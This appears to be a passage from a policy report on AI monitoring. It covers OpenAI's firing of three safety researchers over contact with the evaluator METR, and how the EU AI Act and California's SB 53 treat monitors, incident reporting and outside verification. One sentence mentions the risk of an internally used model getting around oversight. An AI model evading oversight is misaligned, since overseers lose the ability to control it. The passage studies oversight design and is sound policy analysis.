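Evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned this kind of contact. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

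The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said the company cited how he communicated with METR as the reason, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models monitorable. In a letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

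OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. The researchers feared that the company's statements about their dismissals had discouraged others from speaking openly. That could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safer not to talk to evaluators. A precise written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would help both OpenAI and its staff.

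### What the law requires

All of these arrangements depend on a company's consent. The law can instead require monitoring, but a duty to describe a monitor is much weaker than a duty to run one that works, and neither duty guarantees that an outsider will check the monitor.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a working system. For high-risk uses such as hiring, Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it and intervene. Article 72 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, under a written plan. The rules for the main list of high-risk uses are now due to apply from 2 December 2027.

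This "post-market monitoring" differs from having an automated monitor check each action. It could consist largely of performance statistics and customers' complaints. The Act sets no general limit on a provider's miss rate. An office agent that sends lists of overdue accounts would probably not count as high-risk.

Under Article 73, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. This deadline, like California's, starts only when the company notices the incident. Authorities can demand documents and logs, but for most of the listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system.

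Since August 2025, Europe's rules have separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, and track and report serious incidents. The voluntary code of practice adds evaluation by independent outsiders, with exceptions. This is the strongest requirement for outside verification discussed here, but it applies more to the model than to the monitor. Europe's rules also may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

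California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly requires documents. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The framework must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to hire any.

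| Law | A document | A working monitor | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Partly: automatic logs and performance tracking | Usually only if authorities investigate |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Incident tracking, but no particular kind of monitor | Under the voluntary code, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Only if the company's framework promises one | No, but the company must describe any it uses |

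The penalties for breaking a framework would also apply to breaking a promise to monitor all internal use. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk. This gives companies a reason to be accurate, but perhaps also to be vague, since "we use appropriate monitoring" is much harder to disprove than a stated coverage rate.

Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring specific figures, such as the share of each kind of use that a monitor covers and the share of planted violations it misses. An outside assessor would need the power to choose its own sample of sessions. If a regulator appointed the assessor and received the unredacted report, the company could protect its secrets from competitors without deciding who checks its monitor. Assessors would also have less reason to fear losing access over a harsh report.
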